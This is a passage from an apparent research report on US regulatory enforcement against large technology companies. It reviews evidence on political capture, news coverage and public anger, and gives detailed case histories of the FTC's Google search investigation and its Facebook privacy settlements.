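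This affects investigations because the commissioners vote on whether to sue. A commissioner who votes against the president's wishes now risks dismissal, and a company that wants a case dropped may need to persuade only the White House. The president doesn't have to order commissioners to drop a case, since they can guess which votes would get them fired.

One argument for the change is that it makes the FTC more accountable to voters, who can't remove a commissioner but can vote out a president whose agencies are too lenient or too harsh. That accountability depends on voters knowing what the agency does, and few will ever learn that the FTC closed a confidential investigation.

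The ruling doesn't explain why investigations were closed before 2025, when the old protections were in force. The FTC's continued cases against Meta and Amazon also show that a president with more control over an agency won't necessarily use that control to help large technology companies.

### Investigations as a form of pressure

A president who can stop an investigation can also push for one against a critic. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, reported in 2023 that Musk's social network X was showing advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. Several large advertisers then stopped advertising there. In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand for a wide range of documents, as part of an inquiry into whether groups had coordinated advertising boycotts.

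Media Matters sued, and in August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's demand, finding that it was probably retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment. The FTC said it was investigating possible collusion, but it withdrew the demand in April 2026.

The judge's finding suggests that the government was wrong to send the demand. A table of outcomes would list this only as another investigation that ended without a sanction, which a reader could mistake for a failure of accountability. Media Matters still had to pay lawyers and fight the government for almost a year. Another group might have handed over its documents or stopped publishing.

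Technology companies may also face the kind of pressure put on Media Matters. After Musk criticised a spending bill that Trump supported, the administration began a review of SpaceX's federal contracts. Public Citizen describes the review as apparent retaliation. A company that fears such an investigation has a reason to donate even if it has broken no law, so a donation isn't good evidence of guilt.

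### Bought leniency, new priorities and weak cases

A dropped case may be a favour to a company that paid for influence, part of a lawful change of priorities, or simply a weak case. The same company can fit more than one of these descriptions, as three examples from Public Citizen's list show:

| Explanation | What would support it | Example | Complication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bought leniency | Donors do better than non-donors in the same industry and before the same agency | The SEC joined Justin Sun in asking a court to pause its fraud case, and Sun spent $194 million on Trump's crypto ventures | The SEC also dropped matters against crypto companies with no listed tie to Trump |
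| New priorities | A whole class of cases stops, whoever the defendants are | The CFPB freeze stopped five listed investigations, two of them into companies with no listed tie | Companies may have paid for the policy itself |
| Weak case | Courts had already ruled against the agency | The Justice Department dropped its appeal against eBay after a judge had dismissed its lawsuit | eBay had hired a lobbying firm whose founder was finance chair of Trump's inauguration |

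A simple comparison of donors with non-donors can be very misleading when one industry both donates a lot and benefits from a new policy. In an invented example, agencies have 40 crypto matters, 30 of them against donors, and 100 other technology matters, 20 of them against donors. New leaders drop 60% of the crypto matters and 20% of the others without considering donations. They therefore drop 22 of the 50 matters against donors (44%) and 22 of the 90 against non-donors (24%). The rate for donors is almost twice as high, even though donations did not affect any of the decisions.

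Comparing crypto companies only with one another would fix that problem, but it would miss any benefit that political spending brought to the whole industry. Fairshake, a political committee backed by crypto companies, spent over $130 million during the 2024 elections to support candidates who favoured the industry. If that spending helped to produce the new policy, it benefited companies that gave nothing as well as those that donated. The policy could then be lawful and still have been bought, much as Stigler's theory would predict, and the comparison would show no effect.

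Individual decisions can provide better evidence than either comparison. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase, but the case doesn't appear to have been weak. A federal judge had allowed most of it to proceed in 2024, and the SEC said that it wasn't judging the merits. A change in the agency's priorities, or the industry's influence over those priorities, explains the decision better.

The Hewlett Packard Enterprise merger case most strongly suggests a favour to one company. The company hired two Trump allies to argue for the deal, and the Justice Department settled the case in June 2025, shortly before trial. In July the department fired Roger Alford, a senior official in its Antitrust Division, who said publicly in August that well-connected lobbyists had influenced the settlement and that the department's leaders had overridden the division. The department rejected the accusation,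 and Alford's firing may have given him a motive to make it. But his account comes from inside the agency, so it is more direct evidence about the decision than any comparison of donations. It also fits the capture theory's prediction, since it describes political appointees overruling officials who wanted to continue the case.

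## Studies of news coverage and public anger

Political influence is easier to use when few people are watching. When an investigation stalls, many people assume that the agency lost interest because newspapers stopped covering it. That explanation holds only if news coverage changes what the public wants, agencies respond to the public, and their effort falls once the coverage stops. Researchers have good evidence that coverage affects public opinion and company behaviour, but much less on how agencies respond.

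The better studies use cases in which coverage changed for an unrelated reason, such as a newspaper closing or a fine falling just above a cutoff for publicity, rather than relying on a simple correlation between coverage and sanctions.

### What companies do after a local newspaper closes

Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, studied the closure of 33 American daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015. The closures affected 1,357 factories, shops, offices and other facilities of listed companies in 45 or 49 counties (the paper gives both numbers). For each facility, they compared the three years before the closure with the three years after, then compared the change with that at facilities elsewhere. Their data on violations came from Violation Tracker, a database of federal penalties of at least $5,000.

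After a local newspaper closed, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties rose by 15.2%. Heese and colleagues infer that the violations also became more serious, but the gap may reflect how they measured the changes. Most facilities have no violations in most years, so the researchers added one to every number before taking its logarithm. On that scale, going from no violations to one is a rise of 0.69, while going from no penalty to a typical penalty of about $15,000 is a rise of 9.6. If an extra 1.5 facilities in every 100 got one ordinary penalty each year, the researchers would find increases of about 1% in violations and 15% in penalties, even though the typical violation was no more serious than before.

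The 1.1% figure understates the effect. Only 5% to 10% of the facilities in the sample had a violation in a given year, so an increase of 1.5 percentage points would raise a facility's chance of a penalty by between 15% and 30%.

The increase was concentrated at facilities of large companies and of companies that local newspapers had often written about. If economic decline had both closed the newspaper and led struggling companies to cut corners, neighbouring facilities should have been affected too. The increase was also concentrated in counties with few newspapers. Toxic releases rose by about 18%, a figure that doesn't depend on an agency catching violators.

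A weaker test in the study uses the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers, to predict which newspapers would close. Craigslist's arrival raised the chance of a closure by only about half a percentage point, and that estimate is statistically uncertain. Such a weak predictor can produce very inaccurate results.

Something similar seems to happen with politicians. Brad Greenwood and Ted Matherly found more political corruption after local newspapers closed, according to George Mason University (2024).

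The result may not apply to large technology companies. More than half of the violations in the sample concerned workplace safety, and only 28 of the 26,450 concerned consumer protection. A local reporter can talk to people who work at a nearby warehouse, but would find it much harder to learn how an app handles personal data. Google also gets national coverage, which would continue if any one local newspaper closed. Still, local newspapers sometimes uncover wrongdoing at nationally important companies. The Rocky Mountain News, a Denver newspaper that closed in 2009, broke a story about fraud at the telecommunications company Qwest a year before the SEC took action against the company.

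### A press release worth 210 inspections

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, can inspect less than 1% of workplaces in a year. In May 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release for every inspection that led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. OSHA didn't tell employers about the cutoff. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, except that OSHA is more likely to publicise the larger fine. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compares employers just above and just below the cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the violations themselves.

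The cutoff was not strict. In a 2017 draft, Johnson estimated that crossing it raised the chance of a press release by 25 to 30 percentage points. OSHA often inspects a workplace because of an accident or complaint, and publicity might change how often those happen. To avoid this bias, Johnson measured compliance in inspections that had other causes, such as those OSHA had planned in advance.

A press release about one facility led to 73% fewer violations at other facilities in the same industry within about three miles, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). The effect weakened with distance but extended to about 31 miles. Other research had found that a typical inspection led to 48% fewer violations at later inspections of the same facility. Employers therefore seem to have responded more to bad publicity about a neighbour than they would have to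 an inspection of their own.

Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release, because a press release can influence many workplaces at once. The exact number is uncertain, but even 40 inspections, the conservative minimum given in the 2017 draft, would cost far more than a press release.

In Becker's model, bad publicity adds to the sanction. A former director of OSHA said company lawyers had told him their clients feared the agency's press releases more than its fines, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. The school also describes a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised the company's violations.

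But publicity only works if someone who reads it can put pressure on the company. Compliance improved only where unions were strong. In slides from 2022, Johnson adds that the effect was larger in areas with robust local newspapers. The users of a dominant social network are probably more like workers without a strong union. The company's own employees, advertisers or investors could put more pressure on it.

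The press releases also announced violations that OSHA had already found and penalised. An agency that closes an investigation without action has no such finding to publicise. The study therefore gives agencies a good reason to publicise their sanctions, but it provides little evidence on whether they should announce investigations when they open them. Announcing investigations could also deter other companies, but it would harm investigated companies that turn out to have done nothing wrong.

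### The Facebook experiment

Culpepper and colleagues ran an experiment to test how coverage of a technology scandal affects the public. In March 2023 they surveyed people in four countries about their politics and their views on technology companies. Ten days later they invited the same people to a second survey and randomly assigned each person one of two articles. One described the Cambridge Analytica scandal and reported that it affected as many as 87 million Facebook users. The other was a neutral article about the business of a well-known retailer, which was Office Depot in the American version.

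In all, 3,986 people completed both surveys: 983 in France, 1,046 in Germany, 1,001 in the United Kingdom and 956 in the United States. Four questions on a five-point scale measured support for regulation. One asked whether governments should regulate technology companies more, and others asked about privacy and harmful content. The last asked whether people would accept more regulation even if it meant fewer inventions like the iPhone.

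The article about the scandal increased support for regulation in every country, by 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in the United Kingdom. The researchers had expected no effect in the United States, because the largest technology companies have their headquarters there. The article also made people more likely to call the issue personally important, by 0.44 points on average and by 0.55 in the United States and France. People on the left and right responded about equally.

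These moderate changes can matter politically. Among centrists and conservatives who read about the scandal, strong support for regulation rose from 36% in the first survey to 50% in the second. Among progressives who read about it, strong support rose from 53% to 63%. These before-and-after figures are weaker evidence than the comparison with people who read the other article, because answering the same questions twice can itself change people's answers.

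Readers of the scandal article also said they were more likely to sign a petition, contact a representative, join a protest or look for more information. The increase was statistically clear in Germany and the United States but not in France or the United Kingdom. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone actually did these things.

#### How much of the effect was anger?

The scandal article raised anger by 1.58 points, and Culpepper and colleagues estimate that anger accounted for more than 99% of the article's effects. That estimate seems too high. The researchers randomly assigned the articles but not the anger, and the readers who got angriest may have been more open to regulation for other reasons. The estimate also seems inconsistent with the paper's own numbers for one outcome, personal importance, which rose by 0.44 points. Each extra point of anger went with a 0.194-point increase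 in personal importance, so 1.58 points of anger would account for about 0.31 points of the rise, or 70%.

Anger probably still explains much of the response. The article increased support for regulation more among people who had been less angry at the start (0.32 points, compared with 0.13 among the angrier group), so its effect wasn't limited to people who already disliked technology companies.

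It is harder to say exactly what made readers angry, because the article also told them that Facebook had escaped legal liability for the data breach. Culpepper and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the results. Some readers may have been angrier about the lack of a sanction than about the misuse of data. If so, news that an investigation had ended without a sanction could revive public interest in the case.

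#### Did the effect last?

Participants read the article and gave their opinions in the same survey, and the researchers report no later follow-up. The experiment therefore shows what people think soon after reading one article, but not whether those opinions last through an investigation, which can take years.

Survey participants still responded to the scandal even though it was five years old when they read about it. This suggests, indirectly, that the public can become interested again in an old case, which makes a permanent loss of interest less likely. It also fits the occasional revivals that Downs included in the last stage of the issue-attention cycle. But the participants read the article because a researcher gave it to them, and many would never have opened a story about a five-year-old scandal on their own.

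### *Billionaire Backlash* and the American record

In *Billionaire Backlash* (2026), Culpepper and Lee argue more broadly that a scandal can end the quiet politics that favours business, because it gives the public a simple story with a clear villain. They say corporate scandals now do this better than political ones, because voters don't usually associate companies with a party. Somebody still has to turn public anger into a specific law, which can take years. Culpepper and Lee discussed the book in an interview for Grossmann's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy* (2026).

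The book draws on surveys of nearly 70,000 people and on case studies from several countries. Its American cases had mixed results, as Culpepper described them in the interview:

| Scandal | What followed in the United States | What limited the response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goldman Sachs's sale of bad mortgage investments to clients | Republican resistance to the Dodd-Frank financial reforms collapsed within days in 2010 | A 2018 change exempted more banks from some of the rules, including Silicon Valley Bank, which got into a crisis of its own in 2023 |
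| Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance and technology companies | A federal privacy bill that failed | The government was itself involved, and officials consulted the companies closely |
| Exxon's early knowledge of climate change, reported in 2015 | No shift in national policy | Voters had already divided by party over climate change |
| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | A strict privacy law in California | Companies promoted weaker laws in other states |
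| Fraud at the crypto exchange FTX | No clear public demand for new rules | Left-leaning media blamed weak regulation, and right-leaning media blamed its founder's morals |

A Senate inquiry into Goldman Sachs brought the press back to a story it had begun to drop. Public anger had lost some of its focus after the financial crisis, until a subcommittee under Carl Levin obtained about two million of the bank's emails. In some of them, employees called an investment that the bank was selling to clients a "shitty deal". Levin read out the phrase at a televised hearing, and Republicans who still opposed the financial reforms no longer wanted to be seen defending the bank. An agency that keeps its evidence confidential can't revive attention this way until it files a case.

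The California law shows how much can depend on one stubborn person. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, was already collecting signatures for a privacy measure when the Cambridge Analytica story broke. State legislators expected voters to approve it, so they passed their own law, which they could amend later. When companies tried to weaken that law, Mactaggart put a second measure on the 2020 ballot. It passed with about 56% of the vote and allowed only amendments that strengthened it.

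These outcomes mostly concern new laws rather than sanctions, and one can happen without the other. After FTX collapsed, the crypto industry did not face the reforms that its critics wanted, but a jury convicted the company's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. A scandal can also lead to a strict new law while the company at its centre escapes a sanction because the law didn't exist at the time.

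The book also doesn't try to show what scandals usually achieve. Lee told Grossmann that if researchers pooled every scandal, the average effect might be small. He and Culpepper wanted to learn from the exceptions, where scandal led to reform. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes the book much stronger evidence that a scandal can break a political deadlock than that the next scandal will do so.

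Reviewers have questioned whether this can continue. The media scholar Dave Karpf praises the book's evidence but thinks it underestimates how much the media has changed. Scandals reach a wide audience through news organisations, and billionaires now own many of them. Karpf cites the Ellison family's purchase of CBS, which broadcasts the investigative programme *60 Minutes*, and Jeff Bezos's influence over the opinions of The Washington Post. Culpepper and Lee discuss this problem in their final chapter, but Karpf finds their solutions half-hearted. In another review, Brian Tanguay says billionaires and corporations have been gaining power for most of this century, and cites the tax and spending law of July 2025 as an example.

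Karpf doesn't count the stories that owners have suppressed, so the size of the problem is hard to know. The research on newspaper closures gives the concern some support, since companies seem to behave worse when fewer reporters are watching them. But an owner who discourages a few stories does less damage than a closure, and competing news organisations can still publish those stories.

### Do agencies drop cases when coverage stops?

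None of these studies shows that news coverage or public anger makes agencies more active, and the study of newspaper closures offers some evidence against it. If agencies had become much less active when a newspaper closed, the number of penalties should have fallen, but it rose. Heese and colleagues also report in a footnote that they found no significant change in OSHA inspections after a closure.

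This doesn't rule out a smaller effect. In a hypothetical county, companies commit 100 violations a year and agencies penalise 10 of them. After the local newspaper closes, violations rise to 130, and agencies become less diligent and penalise only 9% of them. Penalties still rise from 10 to almost 12, even though each violation is less likely to be penalised. The footnote gives no figures and covers only one agency. OSHA also decides on penalties within weeks of an inspection, so public interest has little time to fade during a case.

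There is better evidence that agencies respond when coverage increases. In the mid-2000s, newspapers reported that many companies had backdated stock options, pretending to have granted them on an earlier day when the share price was lower. *Scandal Enforcement at the SEC* (Choi, Wiechman and Pritchard, 2013) found that the SEC shifted its investigations towards backdating and away from other accounting problems. An earlier abstract of the study, reproduced in *Illinois Corporate Colloquium* (Ribstein, 2011), says this shift happened as media scrutiny increased.

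A case may stall because its lawyers were reassigned after publicity about a different scandal. An outsider might attribute the delay to fading public interest when the actual cause is a shortage of staff.

Later backdating investigations were less likely to target individuals, and share prices fell less when companies disclosed them. Both patterns are roughly what one would expect if the SEC lost interest as the scandal aged, or if it investigated the worst companies first. Research on SEC staff incentives also suggests that investigations begun under media scrutiny are less likely to lead to charges, so a decline in later cases may reflect weak evidence more than lost interest.

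Agencies may also care more about the officials who oversee them than about the public. *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks*, an article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, examines SEC offices implicated in something that damaged the agency's reputation. These offices increased enforcement when only the SEC's leaders and Congress knew which ones were involved, and again when the public found out. The public couldn't see any particular office's investigations at either point, so the offices had little chance to impress it. The researchers think the publicity worked by increasing the pressure from the offices' overseers. If they are right, a case could continue long after news coverage ended if someone in Congress kept asking about it, or be dropped while still in the news if nobody with power over the agency cared.

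The studies also don't measure how long coverage of technology scandals lasts or compare it with how long the investigations take. A useful study would count the articles published about each case every month, from the first report to the agency's decision. It would have to include cases that ended in sanctions as well as those that closed quietly, because the quiet cases alone couldn't show whether coverage lasts longer when a case ends in sanctions.

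Even a very good measurement of how quickly coverage fades might not support the theory. Suppose coverage of nearly every scandal falls by 90% within three months, while investigations take three years. Attention would then fade both in cases that end in large fines and in cases that end without sanctions, so it couldn't explain why the outcomes differ. Fading attention could still explain why sanctions are rare overall, but only if agencies would impose more of them when the public stayed interested.

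Researchers could run a better test by studying cases that lost coverage partway through for an unrelated reason. They have the dates of thousands of SEC investigations and of many newspaper closures. They could find companies whose local newspaper closed while the SEC was investigating them, and check whether those investigations led to charges less often than similar ones elsewhere. The SEC has not released the outcomes, but researchers could match many of the investigations to its public enforcement actions. This test would suit the largest technology companies poorly, because their coverage rarely depends on one newspaper. For them, researchers would probably have to look for cases that a war or an election pushed out of the national news shortly before the agency decided.

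## Case histories: the federal investigations of Google and Facebook, 2011 to 2019

Most closed investigations leave no public record of what an agency's staff advised, but the FTC's investigations of Google and Facebook left substantial public records. Internal memos from the Google antitrust investigation, which ended in January 2013, reached the press in 2015 and 2021. When the FTC settled with Facebook for $5 billion in July 2019, two of its five commissioners voted against the settlement and published their reasons. These records can be used to test the explanations against individual decisions rather than averages across hundreds of companies.

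### What the FTC's staff advised on Google

The FTC opened its Google investigation on June 23, 2011, according to Digital Policy Alert. Websites that competed with Google's own shopping and local services complained of "search bias", meaning that Google displayed its own results prominently and pushed theirs down the page. Some also accused Google of "scraping", or copying their content, and of threatening to drop them from its search results when they protested. Another complaint was that Google made it harder for advertisers to run campaigns on Google and a rival such as Microsoft's Bing at the same time. FTC staff also examined contracts that made Google the exclusive search provider on mobile phones.

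According to the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding Google's Search Practices* (2013), staff reviewed over nine million pages of documents, questioned Google executives and worked with five state attorneys general. A simple shortage of investigators therefore can't explain the outcome, although a trial would have taken many more hours of work.

The FTC's lawyers advised suing Google over scraping, the advertising limits and the exclusive contracts, but not over search bias, the main complaint. *Records Show FTC Botched Google Antitrust Investigation* (2021), an article by the privacy group EPIC, reports that the lawyers wanted to block future exclusive deals with mobile companies.

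The FTC's lawyers had good evidence that Google's advertising limits hurt competitors. Edelman's *Beyond the FTC Memorandum* quotes their memo's account of a Google manager who thought that lifting the limits would give rivals a "significant boost". The manager also expected advertisers to save money, because Microsoft and Yahoo charged less on average for each customer an advertisement brought in. The lawyers also saw risks. According to Luu, a software engineer who summarised the memos, one was that Google could argue that most people reached Bing by going straight to its website, so exclusive contracts elsewhere did Bing little harm.

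The FTC's economists, who work in a separate bureau and write their own memos, argued successfully against suing, according to a Politico investigation that the blog Slackfeed (2021) excerpted.

### The vote of January 2013

All five commissioners voted to close the search-bias inquiry, and the reasons they published concern the merits. Google usually tested how its own results affected users, and moved those results down the page when they made a search worse. Data on clicks suggested that users benefited, and other search engines had made similar changes. The FTC conceded that Google had removed all but one or two comparison-shopping sites from the first page of shopping results, and those sites lost a lot of traffic as a result. But it thought the change could also be an improvement, since users now saw a wider variety of sites. To win, the agency would have had to persuade a court to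 second-guess the design of a popular product.

This part of the case fits the benign explanation and the weak-law explanation about equally well. The commissioners wrote that the practices were not, "on balance, demonstrably anticompetitive". A practice can harm competition even if no one can demonstrate it, so the commissioners may have thought that Google was innocent or only that a case against it would be hard to win. The closing letter from the FTC (2013) did not clear Google either.

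The other complaints had different endings:

| Practice | Advice of the FTC's lawyers | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favouring Google's own results | Don't sue | Closed without action |
| Scraping rivals' content | Sue | Voluntary commitment to stop |
| Limits on advertisers | Sue | Voluntary commitment to stop |
| Exclusive mobile contracts | Sue | Closed without action |

The commitments lasted five years. The chairman, Jon Leibowitz, and Commissioner Julie Brill called them enforceable, while Commissioner Edith Ramirez objected to their form. Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch called them a "non-binding pledge" (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch*, 2013). They do not count as a sanction in this report because no order imposed them.

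Rosch also noted that none of the other commissioners had found reason to believe that these practices broke the law. Three had "strong concerns" about scraping, but only two had them about the advertising limits. An advertising case would therefore have lacked a majority even if both had voted to sue.

The same investigation did produce one sanction, a consent order that limited Google's use of patents essential to technical standards, such as those for phones. If Google had promised to license such a patent on fair terms, it could no longer seek a ban on a competitor's product. *FTC Ends Google Investigation With a 'Slap on the Wrist'* (Sunshine, 2013) notes that the order did not cover search. A researcher counting outcomes could thus record the investigation as ending in a sanction, although the practices that drew most of the complaints did not lead to one.

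At its *Google Press Conference* (2013), the FTC said the deal gave consumers more relief, and sooner, than any other option. One would expect a constrained enforcer to reason this way. The argument supports the commitments better than it supports the decision on mobile contracts, which gave consumers no relief.

### The forecasts that proved wrong

The public learned about the lawyers' advice in 2015, when the FTC mistakenly released every other page of an internal memo, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Revisiting FTC's 2013 Google Decision*. Politico published 312 pages of memos in March 2021. It concluded that regulators had "misread the evidence in front of them", according to an excerpt reposted in Quintarelli's *Molto interessante* (2021).

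Politico listed several of the economists' failed forecasts. They expected people to keep searching mainly from computers. They thought Microsoft, Mozilla or Amazon would compete seriously in phone operating systems, but Google's Android and Apple's iOS came to run nearly all American smartphones. They also saw little room for growth in ads that track people across websites. This last mistake mattered less than it might seem, because most of Google's advertising revenue still comes from search ads, which depend largely on what a person has just typed.

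The forecast about mobile search was the most important. EPIC reports that the commissioners decided not to sue over the mobile contracts because they considered mobile search a small part of the market. The lawyers' memo had given them reasons to doubt this. According to Luu, it cited Google documents showing that mobile searches rose from 9.5% to 17.3% of the total during 2011, and added that both Google and Microsoft expected mobile to overtake desktop computers soon. A forecast that simply extended this rise of 7.8 percentage points a year would have had mobile passing 50% in early 2016. That would have been slightly too late, since Google announced in 2015 that mobile had already passed 50% in the United States.

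An agency can have enough staff, honest officials and a workable law and still close a good case because it is wrong about the future. The usual explanations for failed investigations do not quite cover this kind of forecasting mistake. The risk is probably greatest in new markets, where the past is a poor guide and the company under investigation knows more than the agency about where its business is going.

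Matt Stoller of the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against monopolies, summarized the Google investigation as "the lawyers said sue, and... nothing" (Common Dreams, 2021). His summary omits the lawyers' advice not to sue over search bias, and the commitments and patent order that Google accepted.

Defenders of the decision make some good points, but they are much more persuasive about search bias than about mobile contracts. *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez, and Commissioners Julie Brill and Maureen Ohlhausen*, a reply to the first leak, says that the memo was only a fraction of the agency's analysis and that three Democrats and two Republicans had agreed there was no legal basis for a search case. *The FTC Did Not ‘Fumble the Future’ in Its Google Search Investigation* (Manne and Auer, 2021) also rejects Politico's verdict. *The 2012 FTC staff papers* (Lipscomb,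 2021), by Google's lawyer, stresses the unanimous vote and the finding that changes to search probably benefited consumers. The FTC's four-page closing statement does not mention the mobile contracts.

A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly through exclusive contracts of this kind. The ruling is evidence against the benign explanation, though weaker evidence than it would be if the market had not changed since 2012. By the time of the ruling, Google had the mobile business that the FTC's economists had failed to foresee, so the contracts did more damage than they could have done in 2012.

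The documents give only limited support to the theory of regulatory capture. As the theory predicts, the commissioners declined to bring cases that their lawyers wanted. But their staff was divided, and commissioners from both parties made the same choice, which counts against the view that Google's friends in the Obama administration arranged it. According to Compass Lexecon's *FTC Investigation of Google's Search Practices* (2013), the consulting firm's economists submitted papers and presented findings to FTC staff. Officials may have absorbed a view of the market that suited Google, which would be a subtler kind of influence. However, the FTC also heard from Google's opponents. EPIC reports that Amazon and Facebook privately lobbied the agency about Google.

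Some of the complainants were among the richest companies in the world, and the Google search case still closed. This counts against the theory that cases stall because the victims are too scattered to organise. The reason it closed may never be clear, because nobody has published a record of how each commissioner weighed the lawyers' memo against the economists'.

### Facebook's first settlement

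In November 2011, while the Google investigation was under way, the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving its users in eight ways. Facebook had made public some information that users had marked as private, such as their lists of friends. It had said that apps could see only the data they needed, when they could see nearly everything. It had also falsely told users that their photos would become inaccessible if they left. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2019) includes these details in its account of the 2011 case.

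Facebook settled with the FTC, which made the consent order final in August 2012. The order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices for 20 years. It also required the company to get users' consent before overriding their settings, run a privacy programme and hire an outside assessor to check the programme every two years. Facebook paid no fine. This is good evidence for the weak-law explanation, because the FTC had no power to fine companies for a first privacy violation, and a commissioner was still asking Congress for that power seven years later.

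*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch* (2012) objected that Facebook, in the settlement agreement itself, had "expressly" denied the allegations. Commissioners may accept a settlement only if they have reason to believe that the company broke the law, and Rosch thought an outright denial undermined that belief. The SEC, by contrast, did not let a company accept a sanction while denying the allegations. Rosch also worried that the order might not cover deceptive sharing by apps that ran on Facebook. One newspaper app let readers choose an "only me" setting for what they read, but other people using the app could still see it.

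The trouble did come from apps. According to the FTC's later complaint, four months after the order became final, Facebook removed a warning from its main privacy page that apps used by people's friends could collect their data. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end this access, but it let existing apps keep it for another year and some favoured developers until June 2018. All this allegedly happened while PricewaterhouseCoopers, the outside assessor, was checking the privacy programme. Rosch's legal worry turned out to matter less, because the government could still accuse Facebook itself of misleading users about the apps.

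The order thus gave the FTC power over Facebook but little information about what the company was doing. The agency may have had too few people to watch Facebook closely, or may have trusted the assessor too much. The public record doesn't show whether anyone at the FTC noticed the alleged violations before 2018.

### Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, news organisations reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. The app developer Aleksandr Kogan had collected data on the people who took the quiz and on their friends, most of whom had never heard of it. The consultancy's clients wanted psychological profiles to help aim messages at American voters.

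The FTC announced an investigation the same month. The scandal is a very clear example of a focusing event, since the alleged violations had gone on for years before the agency acted. It also led to a sanction. The settlement came 16 months later, when public anger had had time to cool, so the case gives little support to the idea that agencies become lenient once attention fades. But new stories about Facebook's privacy lapses kept appearing in those months, so the case is not a clean test of what happens when coverage stops.

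The government could seek a civil penalty over the scandal only because Facebook was already under the 2012 order. The order's main effect was to make that penalty possible, although in 2012 it had looked like a settlement without consequences.

The investigation also found problems unrelated to Cambridge Analytica. The complaint alleged that Facebook had used phone numbers for advertising after asking for them as a security measure. It also alleged that facial recognition was on by default for about 60 million users, although Facebook had implied that they would have to turn it on.

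### How large was $5 billion?

The penalty was about 7% of Facebook's 2019 revenue of $70.7 billion, or 9% of its 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020), which had to approve the deal, put it at nearly a quarter of Facebook's after-tax profit in 2018. The FTC (2019) called it almost 20 times the largest earlier privacy or data-security penalty anywhere. Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked, according to MIT Technology Review, but this doesn't prove that the fine was too small, because investors may have feared something worse.

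The two sides inside the FTC measured the penalty differently. The government counted about 900 million views of pages with allegedly deceptive statements and treated each view as a violation. The penalty then came to $5.56 per violation, according to the Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty* (2019). Courts had awarded $2.54 per violation against the satellite television company Dish Network and about 10 cents against Reader's Digest. Facebook would have owed about $2.3 billion at the Dish Network rate and $90 million at the Reader's Digest rate. The legal maximum of $42,530 per violation would have come to $38 trillion, which no court would have imposed.

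Chopra compared the penalty with what Facebook had gained from the violations. When Google broke an FTC order in an earlier privacy case, the agency estimated the company's gain at no more than $4 million and obtained $22.5 million, more than five times as much. A $5 billion penalty would match that ratio only if Facebook had gained no more than about $890 million, or 1.6% of its 2018 revenue. Chopra thought the true figure was well above $5 billion. If so, the violations were profitable even after Facebook was caught, and the penalty failed Becker's test for deterrence.

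Chopra was right to ask how much Facebook earned from the alleged violations, since a penalty's deterrent effect depends on that figure. But his dissent gave no estimate, and the majority did not publish one either. The amount remains unknown, so nobody can say whether the largest privacy penalty in American history was large enough to deter.

### Three votes for settling and two against

The FTC approved the settlement by three to two. Its chairman, Joe Simons, said the alternative was years of litigation that would probably have achieved "far less", according to Next TV's *FTC's Simons*. The settlement also required Facebook to create an independent privacy committee on its board, review the privacy risks of each new product and accept a stronger outside assessor. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had to certify compliance every quarter and could face civil or criminal penalties for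 a false statement.

Commissioner Christine S. Wilson said in her prepared remarks (Wilson, 2019) that the FTC's staff had recommended the settlement. This weakens the capture explanation, since the majority was following its staff's advice. Wilson also said that the FTC had no authority to remove Zuckerberg, and that Congress should decide what data companies may collect, not an agency enforcing an old order.

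Chopra answered that the new order let Facebook decide how much data to collect, "as long as it creates a paper trail". The board committee could not veto anything, and Zuckerberg controlled nearly 60% of the shareholders' votes. Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter thought the FTC should have sued Facebook and Zuckerberg, and complained that the public would learn almost nothing about whether the company complied.

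Both dissenters also objected to the settlement's release of claims against Facebook. The settlement resolved "any and all claims" that Facebook, its officers or its directors had violated the 2012 order before June 12, 2019, including violations that the FTC did not know about. It also resolved every claim that the agency knew about by that date under the FTC Act's ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The release was narrower than some news reports suggested, because the government kept the right to bring all other claims, including antitrust claims, and to sue over deceptive practices that it discovered later. The government told the court that it knew of no violations beyond those in its complaint.

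The release of the executives is the hardest part to defend. Chopra pointed out that the majority cited no deposition of Zuckerberg or any other Facebook officer, and that Facebook had resisted handing over documents from Zuckerberg's files. The FTC regularly questions and charges the heads of small companies. In the same week, it accepted settlements that restricted how Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, could do business.

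The constrained-enforcer explanation predicts this, since Facebook could afford to resist for years and Kogan could not. The release may also have made the settlement larger. It protected the executives, but shareholders paid the $5 billion, so the executives had a reason to offer more of the company's money to get it. It is unknown whether they did. By settling when it did, the FTC also gave up its best chance to find out what Zuckerberg knew.

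The vote followed party lines, with Republicans in favour and Democrats against. The published statements read like an honest disagreement about how far a regulator should go, though the split could also reflect political influence.

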